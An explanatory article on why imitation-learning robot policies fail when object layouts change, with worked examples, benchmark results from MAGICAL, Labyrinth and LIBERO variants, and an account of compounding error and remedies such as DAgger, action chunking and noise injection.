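# Why imitation learning fails when the environment's configuration changes, and whether representing the demonstrator's intent can fix it

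## Imitation learning, configurations and intent

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train an agent, such as a robot arm, a car or a simulated figure, to act by copying recorded examples of someone doing a task. These examples, called demonstrations, often come from a person steering the agent by hand. Imitation learning is attractive because nobody has to write down what the task consists of. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes an owner who spends a few hours steering a new domestic robot through doing the laundry, tending the plants and feeding a pet salamander, after which the robot should manage alone. Park and Levine (2026) write in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that large-scale robot control relies mainly on imitation learning, particularly its simplest form, behavioural cloning.

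An imitation learning agent that reliably puts a cup on a shelf can fail once the cup and shelf have been moved, although the task is the same. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026), in *Beyond Mimicry*, regard such failures as the norm wherever test conditions differ from the demonstrations, and they blame the field for measuring success by how well an agent replays what it saw. One proposed remedy is to infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, represent that goal abstractly, and pursue it in the new setting. It is still an open question in robotics whether this works, and whether it works better than recording more varied demonstrations.

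### States, actions and policies

The standard model of an acting agent is the Markov decision process. A state s is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the arm and the objects are and how fast they are moving. An action a is something the agent can do in that state. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state until the agent finishes or runs out of time, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that episode.

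A policy, written π(a | s), maps the state to a probability for each action. Robots mostly get camera images, which show only part of the state, so their policies map images to actions, but little else in this account changes. Reinforcement learning adds a reward, a number the agent receives at each step, and searches for the policy that collects the most reward in total. In imitation learning, the agent receives no reward and learns only from the demonstrations.

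### The configuration as a context variable

A Markov decision process describes one environment, so describing the same task in many layouts requires a family of them. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced this idea with the example of a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, location and device. These factors stay fixed throughout a visit and affect the whole interaction, but they are not directly observable to the site.

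Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the same idea into a general account of what a policy needs to work in a new environment. Each episode has a context c, which can change between episodes but not within one, so the full state is the pair (s, c) and every transition to a different c has probability zero. The context can affect where things start, how they respond to being pushed, what the camera shows and what counts as success. A configuration is a value of c. Training and testing use different sets of contexts, and a test is zero-shot with respect to configuration if the agent gets no demonstrations or further training in the test contexts.

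The task stays the same when c changes because the success test is one fixed rule applied to both s and c. For example, the rule "the block is in the tray" stays the same even though the coordinates that satisfy it depend on where the tray stands. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) use a labyrinth whose walls, start and goal make up the context. All of these can change while the task remains getting from start to goal. They built the labyrinth because the usual test environments for imitation, such as Atari games and simulated walking robots, evaluate an agent under the conditions it trained in, where it can score well even if it has learned only the demonstrated route.

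The formalism alone guarantees very little. Kirk and colleagues point out that it is easy to design families in which nothing learned in the training contexts is useful in the test contexts. Any method that transfers must therefore rely on some assumption about what the contexts have in common. One candidate is the demonstrator's intent.

### Behavioural cloning on a small table

In this example, a table is 10 units wide and 10 deep, with positions written as (x, y). A block lies at (2,5) and a tray at (8,5). The agent can slide the block one unit at a time right, left, up (towards larger y) or down. In the only demonstration, a person slides the block six units right, into the tray. This gives six state-action pairs as training data: block at (2,5), right; block at (3,5), right; and so on up to block at (7,5), right.

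Behavioural cloning treats such pairs as an ordinary prediction problem. It adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make this loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

N is the number of demonstrated pairs, six in this case. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action, averaged over those pairs. A policy that gives "right" a probability of 0.5 in all six states has a loss of about 0.69. With a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.11, and with a probability of 1 it is zero, the lowest possible value.

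The loss is summed only over states the demonstrator visited, so it does not depend on what the policy would do if the block or the tray were anywhere else. A policy that always outputs "right", whatever is on the table, reaches a loss of zero, and so does a policy that locates the tray and moves the block towards it. Because the loss is the same for both, which one training produces depends on the network, the way it receives its input and the details of the optimisation.

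Current systems use a more elaborate version. Park and Levine describe the standard method as flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into plausible actions, combined with action chunks, in which the policy executes a sequence of actions (25 in several of their experiments) before taking a new observation. The loss formula is different, but it is still an average over recorded states and the actions that followed them.

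In a new layout, the block is at (3,1) and the tray is at (3,9). The task is unchanged, so the agent should slide the block 8 units up. If it instead replays the demonstrated motion, 6 units to the right, the block ends at (9,1). The block is then 6 units from the tray horizontally and 8 vertically, or 10 units in a straight line. It started only 8 units away, so replaying a flawless demonstration gives a worse result than doing nothing.

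Trained networks often behave less crudely than this, but not always. Toyer and colleagues trained agents on simple block-moving tasks, using ten demonstrations per task with the objects always in the same arrangement, and then shifted the objects. In one task, the agent had to push a block out of a region of the wrong colour. It drove much the same forward arc wherever it started. Gavenski and colleagues call this kind of behaviour mimicry, in which the agent finds the demonstrated state most like the current one and repeats the action that went with it. They grant that mimicry works perfectly well in a controlled environment. For example, sliding six units to the right is enough on a production line where the tray is bolted down.

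*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best-known form of adversarial imitation, GAIL, which trains two networks against each other. A discriminator estimates whether a state-action pair came from the demonstrator or from the policy. The policy acts in the environment and is trained by reinforcement learning to produce pairs that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the demonstrator's. If training succeeds completely, the policy visits the same state-action pairs as the demonstrator, equally often. This takes a lot of practice in the environment, about as much in Ho and Ermon's experiments as training the demonstrator from a reward had taken. Unlike behavioural cloning, which matches single decisions, GAIL matches whole trajectories, but those trajectories still come from the demonstrated layout. If the state omits the tray's position, an agent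 that matched the demonstrator's pairs on the rearranged table would bring the block to (2,5), slide it six units right, and leave it on bare wood at (8,5).

A third approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function under which the demonstrations come out as close to optimal.

### Three kinds of configuration change

Moving the tray and repainting it both change the configuration, but they make very different demands on an agent. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) captures part of this difference by calling a change visual if it alters the images the agent sees at the start, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. In the paper's running example, putting a carrot on a plate, a new surface colour is only visual, while a new position for the carrot is both visual and behavioural.

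An appearance change alters how the scene looks but not which actions are correct. For example, if the table gets a blue cloth or the lamp moves, the agent only has to keep using the demonstrated motion.

A movement change requires a different movement to reach the same outcome. On the rearranged table, for example, the block must still end up in the tray and sliding still gets it there, but the direction and distance are new. The change may not be visible, as when a heavier block looks the same but needs a harder push.

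A means change is more drastic because no adjusted version of the demonstrated movement will work. If the tray now has a high rim, sliding the block fails at any angle and over any distance, so the agent has to lift it. If instead the tray is full, an empty box stands beside it, and the person was clearing the table, the agent should put the block in the box. Even the outcome then differs from the demonstrated one, although the purpose is the same.

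Gao and colleagues do not separate movement changes from means changes, since an expert acts differently in both. The distinction is blurry (a new grip could count as either), but it is worth drawing because the two kinds of change call for different knowledge. An agent must have learned that the block goes in the tray to cope with a movement change, whereas coping with the full tray requires some idea of why the block goes there.

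Psychologists who study copying in children and animals make much the same distinction. In *The direct perception hypothesis*, reproducing an effect by means other than those observed counts as emulation, not imitation. *Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos* relays a finer division. In end-state emulation, the observer reproduces the result it saw without reference to the actions that produced it. In goal emulation, the observer attributes a goal to the demonstrator and develops its own strategy for reaching the result.

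Layout changes, in which objects, goals or obstacles move while the task stays the same, are mostly movement changes. They can become means changes, for example when an obstacle closes off the only route along which the block could slide.

### Representing the intent

The intent behind a demonstration is what the demonstrator was trying to bring about, as distinct from the movements used. *Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* (2024) uses the term more broadly and also counts a style of motion among an agent's intents. An intent-level representation describes the demonstrator's purpose in a form that an agent can carry out in a configuration the demonstration never showed. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) groups together methods that set aside the demonstrator's exact motion and recover a command, a symbolic goal or a series of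 intermediate states. It describes them as particularly suitable where a human and a robot must move very differently to reach the same result.

In the table example, "block in the tray" is such a description, while "six units right" and "block at (8,5)" are not. It refers to the tray rather than the tray's original position, so on the rearranged table the target becomes (3,9) and the block must slide eight units up. A person or system still has to link the word "tray" to a particular object in the scene, a step known as grounding. "Block in the tray" is also a guess about the demonstrator's intent, since the one demonstration fits "block on the right-hand side of the table" just as well.

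Such descriptions come in four main forms:

- A reward is a function that gives each state a number, for instance minus the distance between block and tray, and the agent looks for the behaviour that earns the highest total.
- A goal condition is a statement that is either true or false of a state, such as in(block, tray). The method in *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (2019) extracts a list of such statements from a video of a person in one environment, and a planner then works out how a robot can make them true in another.
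- A program is a set of instructions that takes its measurements from the scene when it runs: find the tray, compute the displacement from the block, slide the block by that much. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID*, have a coding agent write programs of this sort from a single visual demonstration by a person, and they build them out of relations between objects because a program with fixed positions or distances can fail once the scene changes.
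- A learned concept is a list of numbers that steers a generative model, one that has already trained on many other tasks. In *Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* the model's weights stay frozen while an optimiser adjusts the list until the model can reproduce a handful of demonstrations, and the same list then drives the model from starting states that no demonstration contained.

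## How much performance is lost when the layout changes

Extracting a demonstrator's intent is worthwhile only if ordinary imitation does badly without it. Several research groups have measured how badly it does by training agents on demonstrations from one set of configurations and testing them on another. The performance loss ranges from almost none to complete failure, depending heavily on which objects moved and how far.

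### One fixed arrangement

In 2020, Toyer and colleagues designed the MAGICAL benchmark to test one kind of change at a time. A small robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks across a flat workspace and drives over coloured goal regions. In the simplest of the eight tasks, the robot drives into a region and stays there. In harder ones, it has to push every block of the region's colour into the region, line up all the blocks, or sort them into clusters by shape. All ten demonstrations of a task begin from the same starting state, which the designers chose so that a human observer could work out the goal.

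An agent that achieves no more than a motionless robot scores 0, and one that matches a perfect demonstrator scores 1. After scoring each agent on the demonstrated arrangement, Toyer and colleagues scored it again on variants that each randomise one feature. The jitter variant shifts the robot and every object by up to 5% of the possible range. The layout variant puts the robot and blocks anywhere, at any angle, and moves and resizes the goal regions. Other variants change the blocks' colour, shape or number, or the friction. These are the mean scores across all the tasks:

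| Method | Demonstrated layout | Jitter of up to 5% | Randomised layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Behavioural cloning, no image augmentation | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Behavioural cloning, fixed view | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Behavioural cloning, all tasks together | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| GAIL, no image augmentation | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
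| GAIL, fixed view | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| GAIL, all tasks together | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

Behavioural cloning keeps most of its score when objects shift slightly but loses more than three quarters of it when they move freely. The averages overstate how well both methods handle the randomised layout, because nearly all the points there came from two tasks, driving into a region and pushing a single block into the opposite corner. Scores on the other six were close to zero. In the corner task, even the randomised variant starts the robot and the block near the same corner as before.

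The other rows show the results of three common remedies. Image augmentation means training on altered copies of the recorded images, which here were slightly shifted, rotated, recoloured or noisy. It raised behavioural cloning's score from 0.37 to 0.56 under jitter but only from 0.12 to 0.14 on the randomised layout. This is roughly what one would expect, since small shifts in the training images resemble only small shifts of the objects. Training one network on all eight tasks, which might have taught it more general skills, did not change behavioural cloning's score on the randomised layout and lowered GAIL's.

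The choice of camera view mattered more. By default the agents had an agent-centred view, which keeps the robot at the same place and angle in every image. With a fixed view of the whole workspace, the layout scores of both methods dropped to almost zero. In the region task, agents with the agent-centred view tended to turn until the region was in the middle of the image and then drive forward, which works wherever the region is. Agents with the fixed view often spun on the spot or got stuck in a corner. The agent-centred view helped without anyone extracting the demonstrator's intent, because it made the region's position relative to the robot easy to use and the task was simple.

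In other cases the agents made cruder mistakes. They repeated the forward arc described earlier, and sometimes drove to one side of a block that had shifted only a little. MAGICAL is now mostly of historical interest, because its agents were small networks that learned everything from ten demonstrations, but it shows how bad the problem is when agents have no other source of knowledge.

### A hundred mazes

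Gavenski and Rodrigues supported their criticism of the usual test environments with an experiment in MountainCar, where an agent must build momentum to get a car up a hill. They recorded one successful sequence of actions and replayed it blindly in 100 new episodes. The average score was −104.87, and anything above −110 counts as solving the task.

Their Labyrinth benchmark (2025) rules this trick out. The agent sees an image of a whole maze and moves one tile at a time, and the software guarantees that no maze appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. For mazes of 5 by 5 tiles, each set contains 100 mazes, all with the start at the bottom left and the goal at the top right. Gavenski and Rodrigues trained six methods on the shortest routes. Besides behavioural cloning and GAIL, these were DAgger, which can ask the demonstrator for the correct action in states the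 agent reaches by itself; SQIL, a reinforcement learning method; and BCO and IUPE, which learn from recorded states without the actions. They then tested the agents in unseen mazes, and separately kept the walls but moved the start, or both the start and the goal. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the goal:

| Method | Training mazes | Same walls, new start | Unseen mazes | Same walls, new start and goal |
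|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 37 | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| DAgger | 57 | 62 | 4 | 0 |
| GAIL | 61 | 68 | 3 | 0 |
| BCO | 70 | 73 | 3 | 0 |
| SQIL | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| IUPE | 75 | 80 | 5 | 0 |

The agents' scores rose slightly when the start moved, perhaps because the original start is the corner furthest from the goal. The agents almost always failed when the walls changed, and they never reached a goal that had moved. In every training maze the goal was at the top right, so an agent could copy all the demonstrations perfectly without using the goal's position.

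Much of the original loss on unseen mazes came from the network and the length of training. Behavioural cloning had solved only 37% of its training mazes, which suggests that it had not finished learning them. When Gavenski and Rodrigues trained it for ten times as long, it solved all the training mazes and 34% of the unseen ones. With a larger image network, ResNet-18, it solved 53% of the unseen ones. The demonstrations were the same throughout.

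Gavenski and Rodrigues believe that the better network learned cleaner image features but still did not learn to navigate. That may be too harsh, since the policy solves half of the mazes it has never seen. However, moving mostly up and right already helps a lot when every route runs between the same two corners. The zeros for moved goals come from the smaller network and shorter training.

The effects of changing the walls and of moving the start and goal are easier to tell apart in the smallest mazes. At 3 by 3 tiles, behavioural cloning solved 53% of the training mazes and 66% of the unseen ones, so new walls did no harm. But it solved only 13% when the start and goal moved. Each set has just 32 mazes at this size, so one maze is worth about three percentage points, but the drop is much too large for the small sample size to explain.

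### The generalisation boundary

A success rate averaged over all test configurations does not show how much change a policy can take. Gavenski and colleagues therefore proposed in 2026 to measure a "generalisation boundary", the greatest distance from the training configurations at which a policy still performs acceptably:

δ_π(p) = sup { d ∈ [0, δ_C] : SR_π(d) ≥ p }

Here p is the lowest acceptable success rate, and SR_π(d) is the success rate of policy π averaged over all configurations at distance d from training. δ_C is the largest distance between any training configuration and any test configuration, and "sup" (supremum) is the upper end of the set of distances that pass.

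Suppose a researcher moves the tray from the earlier table example by 1, 2, 3 or 4 units. One policy succeeds 96%, 92%, 60% and 12% of the time. Another succeeds 65% of the time at every distance, which is also the first policy's average. With p = 0.9, the first policy has a boundary of 2 and the second has a boundary of 0, assuming it still succeeds on the demonstrated layout. With p = 0.5, the order reverses, and the boundaries are 3 and 4. Which policy is better depends on how far trays move in practice and how serious a failure is.

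A weakness of this definition is that it uses only the greatest distance at which the policy passes and ignores failures at shorter distances. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time at 1 unit, 30% at 2 and 95% at 3 gets a boundary of 3. This could easily happen if the distance measure does not correspond to difficulty, for instance if the three-unit move lies along the demonstrated path and the two-unit move does not.

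A good measure of the distance between configurations is hard to find. For configurations that are lists of symbols, Gavenski and colleagues recommend counting the insertions and deletions that turn one list into the other. For example, changing red, blue and green blocks into red, yellow and green ones takes one deletion and one insertion. This works well for colours and numbers of blocks but is much less suitable for layouts, because replacing a coordinate counts the same whether the tray has moved a centimetre or a metre.

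### Robot models that take instructions

The large models that now control robot arms are very different from the policies tested on mazes and coloured blocks. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start from a network already trained on images and text, train it on demonstrations from many robots, and then fine-tune it on the tasks at hand. OpenVLA, for example, was trained on more than 970,000 recorded robot trajectories. If training on other tasks is enough for a policy to cope with a moved object, these models should be able to do so.

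Most researchers test VLAs on LIBERO, which has four suites totaling 40 simulated household tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test episodes repeat the training tasks with shifts in object position too small to notice. Many models score above 90%, but this may show little more than that they memorized the training tasks.

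Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered the same tasks in seven ways and tested ten models and variants without further training. In the layout test, they added unfamiliar objects to the scene, changed the position and orientation of the target object, or did both. The success rates were as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Unaltered tasks | Altered layout | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
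| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 31.6 | 44.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 77.1 | 20.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 72.3 | 23.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites at once | 97.6 | 73.2 | 24.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 70.4 | 23.8 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 70.3 | 15.2 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 63.9 | 24.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 34.3 | 60.9 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 76.5 | 21.0 |

UniVLA and RIPT-VLA perform almost equally well on the unaltered tasks, but one loses almost three times as much performance as the other when the layout changes. Averaged over the ten models, changing the layout lowered success by about 30 points, while changing the camera viewpoint or the robot arm's starting pose lowered it by about 60 each. For π0, a new starting pose reduced the success rate from 94.2% to 6.6%, even though every object was in its usual place.

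Combining changes lowers success further. In a separate series of trials, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 71.8% of the time with an altered layout, 57.3% with an altered camera, and 36.0% with both. The last figure is somewhat below the 41% predicted by multiplying the first two.

The layout figures should be split by type of change, because an extra object that stays out of the way does not change the task. For five of the models (π0, π0-fast, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA), Fei and colleagues found that extra objects reduced success only marginally, while moving the target object caused a large drop. The combined score therefore understates how much success drops when objects or goals move. It also mixes two separate abilities, picking out the right object among others and reaching it in a new place.

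Fei and colleagues tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional trajectories with varied scenes. This raised its success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 68.7% to 77.6% under layout changes. They produced the trajectories by replaying recorded actions in altered scenes and keeping the successful runs. Replay is unreliable once the target has moved, so the new data included extra objects but no moved targets.

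Two further tests showed that these models made little use of the written instruction, the most direct statement of intent that a robot could receive. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the suite in which the robot picks up a named object, and its performance dropped badly only on the suite of long tasks. When they kept the scene but asked for a different object in it, success fell almost to zero, usually because the robot went for the old target. In one run, the robot was told to put the butter in the basket but fetched the alphabet soup.

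Zhou and colleagues found that a model told to pick up the salad dressing made much the same motion when the bottle was replaced with alphabet soup or removed. They also saw little change in the motion when they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters.

They also moved the target object by increasing amounts, which roughly measures where each model stops generalising. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once the object was moved more than 0.2 units, while the newer π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at up to about 0.4 units. On the suite where the goal varies from task to task, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded when positions changed, and π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time.

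π0 scores 70% on the altered layout test in LIBERO-Plus and zero on the one in LIBERO-PRO, though both build on the same tasks. This is probably because they change the layout in different ways. Some LIBERO-Plus scenes only add objects that the task doesn't involve, and when a target is moved, it keeps the relations to other objects that the task depends on. LIBERO-PRO changes both the absolute and the relative positions of objects. A policy that reaches roughly towards the position it learned in training and corrects a little at the end could do well on LIBERO-Plus but fail on LIBERO-PRO.

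### Scores in 2026

Newer models have closed much of the gap on LIBERO-Plus. In the benchmark's published version, the best of the original models succeeded on about 74% of the layout tasks. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reports 89.9%. Across all seven kinds of change, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026) reach 94.6% with the model in *CogACT2*. They deliberately kept its architecture simple and focused on training data: 2.5 million robot episodes, recordings of human hands, and still images converted into examples of where a robot hand should move.

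A high total does not guarantee a high layout score, however. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall but only 58.4% on layout, while *PLaW-VLA* has a relatively high layout score but a total of only 72.7%. A total of 94.6% means about 540 failures. If all of them were among the benchmark's 1,525 layout tasks, the layout score would be only about 64%, although such extreme clustering is unlikely.

Progress is also uneven. *JevVLA* (2026) reaches 84.1% on altered layouts. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026) falls from 96.8% on the unaltered tasks to 79.1% on altered layouts, a drop of nearly 18 points, which is only slightly less than OpenVLA-OFT's a year earlier. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists four models from 2026 conferences that were trained only on standard LIBERO and score between 68.8% and 75.1% on altered layouts.

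Small differences between these scores mean little, because the papers do not all run the same test. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses a 15% sample of the tasks. *Flex-π* (2026) identifies a fault in the released test code, which adds stray labels about the camera and starting state to instructions that should have stayed unchanged. Some scores come from the faulty code and some from a corrected version.

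The gap remains wide on LIBERO-PRO. Wu, Matsushima and Ota compared five models on it in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (June 2026). Their own model computes a set of internal vectors as a kind of plan before it chooses actions. With objects in new positions, it succeeded 39.3% of the time, averaged over the four suites, compared with 26.8% for π0.5 and less than 6% for each of the other three. Most of the gain came from a single suite, where success rose from 19% to 54.5%.

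The same models did far better with restyled objects or reworded instructions. π0.5 succeeded at least 91% of the time in every suite when only the wording changed. Wu and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because a policy can pass such tests by repeating nearly the same motion and ignoring the change.

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a general reasoning model on LIBERO without demonstrations, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only finishing the task. The model looks at the camera images, reasons in words and then chooses the next position of the robot's hand. It succeeds 74.4% of the time on the unaltered tasks and 57.4% on new tasks in familiar scenes. For π0.5, which learned from demonstrations, they cite 0.75% on the new tasks.

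That last figure is doubtful as a benchmark for π0.5, since Wu and colleagues report 24.8% for it on the test of the same name. Either way, the 57.4% shows that the new tasks are not simply too hard for a robot in these scenes. But it comes from a model that practised with a reward, so it does not show that imitation has solved the problem.

### The same score from different failures

These benchmarks differ in what the agents had a chance to learn. A MAGICAL agent sees one arrangement, and nothing in its data shows which features of that arrangement could have been different. A Labyrinth agent sees a hundred sets of walls but only one goal position. A VLA sees a wide variety of scenes in its earlier training and is then fine-tuned on tasks in which each object's position hardly varies. A poor layout score may reflect missing information for the MAGICAL agent, but for the VLA it may mean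 that fine-tuning has overwritten or bypassed something the model had learned. A remedy's success on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it would help on another.

*RoboSeed* cautions that the categories of change in the LIBERO-Plus benchmark differ in difficulty and composition, so a lower score on layout than on lighting does not show what caused the difference.

In the table example, a single score doesn't distinguish between three policies that fail for different reasons. All three score zero on the rearranged table because none brings the block to the tray. The first slides the block right, as in the demonstration, regardless of where the tray is. The second has wrongly learned that the goal is to put the block on the right-hand side of the table, and does so competently. The third heads for the tray, but a small slip pushes the block into a position that no demonstration covered,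 and its actions from there make no sense. More demonstrations with the tray in other places could correct the first two policies, but they might do little for the third, which already has the right goal.

To tell such failures apart, researchers have to vary one suspected cause while keeping the layout fixed. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this for small errors in the robot's actions by adding random noise to the actions of π0 on ordinary LIBERO tasks. Noise of 2.5% of the largest allowed action cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and at 5% it failed completely.

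## Small errors that carry the policy away from what it was shown

The RobustVLA experiment did not change the layout, yet small errors in π0's actions still made it fail. A learned policy makes small errors even without added noise. Each error shifts the next state a little, and after enough of them the policy reaches a state that no demonstration covered, where its next action is likely to be worse. This is called drift, or compounding error. It explains many failures of behavioural cloning, but less of the layout problem than one might expect.

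### How one mistake can cost a whole episode

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as training examples. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) traced drift to the failure of this assumption in imitation learning, where the policy's own actions determine which states it meets next. They showed that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the episode's length.

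Suppose an episode has T steps, each step has a loss between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. Let ε be the probability that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits.

1. Until its first mistake, the policy does exactly what the demonstrator would do. It is therefore still in the demonstrator's states, where ε applies.
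2. Adding up the error rates of all T steps gives a chance of at most εT that the policy makes a mistake somewhere in the episode.
3. After a mistake, the policy may be in states that ε does not describe. At worst it never recovers and pays the full cost of every remaining step, which is at most T.
4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most εT × T = εT².

Suppose a policy agrees with the demonstrator 99% of the time (ε = 0.01) and runs for 100 steps (T = 100). If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100, which is the most any policy can lose in 100 steps, so it gives no guarantee about this policy's performance.

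The actual loss depends on where the mistakes fall. If they are equally likely at every step, the first one comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sets out. At worst, the policy loses that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Summing over t gives an expected loss of about 37 steps out of 100. But an average error of 0.01 could also mean that the policy always gets the first step wrong and every later one right. It then goes off course at the first step of every episode and can lose all 100 steps.

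### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed to collect the demonstrator's advice in the states that the policy itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works like this:

1. Record some demonstrations and train a first policy on them by behavioural cloning.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it visits.
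3. Ask the demonstrator which action they would take in each of those states, and add the answers to the dataset.
4. Train a new policy on the whole dataset and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the policy that does best on validation data.

In step 2, the demonstrator can take over for a fraction of the time steps, and that fraction shrinks each round. This keeps poor early policies from filling the dataset with states that a better policy would never visit.

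DAgger lowers the cost because ε is now measured on the states the policy itself reaches, so it still applies after a mistake. Let u be the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The expected extra cost is then at most about uTε. If recovering from a mistake takes three steps, the bound in the example is 3 × 100 × 0.01 = 3, compared with 100 for cloning. When a mistake can't be undone, as when the robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The guarantee also requires one policy that fits all the collected states well.

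Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Recording more laps by the human driver did not reduce the cloned policy's falls, because the laps were similar and did not show how to recover. The policy trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got Mario stuck right up against one. The simulator generated these stages at random, so varied layouts alone did not prevent drift.

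### When cloning avoids the quadratic cost

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth in error can often be avoided without DAgger. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss from the table example, assuming that the demonstrator is deterministic, that the policy applies the same rule at every step, and that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy.

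Their proof directly limits the chance of a mistake anywhere in the episode, instead of multiplying a per-step error by T. For example, a candidate policy that goes wrong in 5% of episodes contradicts about one demonstration in twenty, however long the episodes are, so a moderate number of demonstrations rules it out. In the running example, the amount of data that guarantees ε = 0.01 under the older analysis also limits the chance of any mistake in the whole episode to 1%, up to a constant factor, so the expected cost is about 1 instead of 100. Foster and colleagues also proved that DAgger-style queries cannot improve on this in the worst case without further assumptions about the policies.

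Human demonstrators, however, sometimes slip. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees demonstrations with random slips but must perform as well as the demonstrator would without slips. If the learner has only recordings, the number of demonstrations it needs grows exponentially with episode length, roughly as one over the chance that a demonstration contains no slips. If 5% of actions are slips, that chance is 0.6% for 100 steps and 0.0035% for 200. If the learner can also ask the same imperfect demonstrator what to do in the states it reaches, the number of queries it needs grows only polynomially. The experiments used language models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect for robots is unclear.

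*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the assumption that the robot can fully reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. If it cannot, for instance because its sensors are poorer, it must make some mistakes, and it can learn which ones are serious only by interacting with the environment.

A more serious problem for robotics is that a robot arm's actions are continuous, so the policy almost never matches the demonstrator exactly. Its success depends on how far it deviates and whether the deviation grows. If each step multiplies a deviation by 1.05, one millimetre becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such exponential growth can occur even in a stable system, where disturbances die away by themselves. The proof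 uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations alone. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the demonstrator well will destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

Plain cloning still works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. In stable systems, more complex policies, including those that execute actions in chunks, can also avoid exponential error growth. In unstable systems, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can rule it out.

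### Chunks and noise

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, worked out when two common remedies stop small errors from growing. One is action chunking, which means executing several actions for each new observation. This works if the system is stable while the chunk runs, as it often is when the policy outputs target positions and a low-level controller moves the arm to them. Small deviations then fade before the policy can react badly to them.

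The other remedy, noise injection, also works when the system is unstable without feedback. While the demonstrator acts, the equipment adds small random disturbances to the executed actions, but the dataset records the actions the demonstrator intended. The demonstrations therefore include recoveries from small errors. Some demonstrations must be noise-free, because the disturbances also shift the path the policy learns. Unlike DAgger, noise injection needs only one round of data collection.

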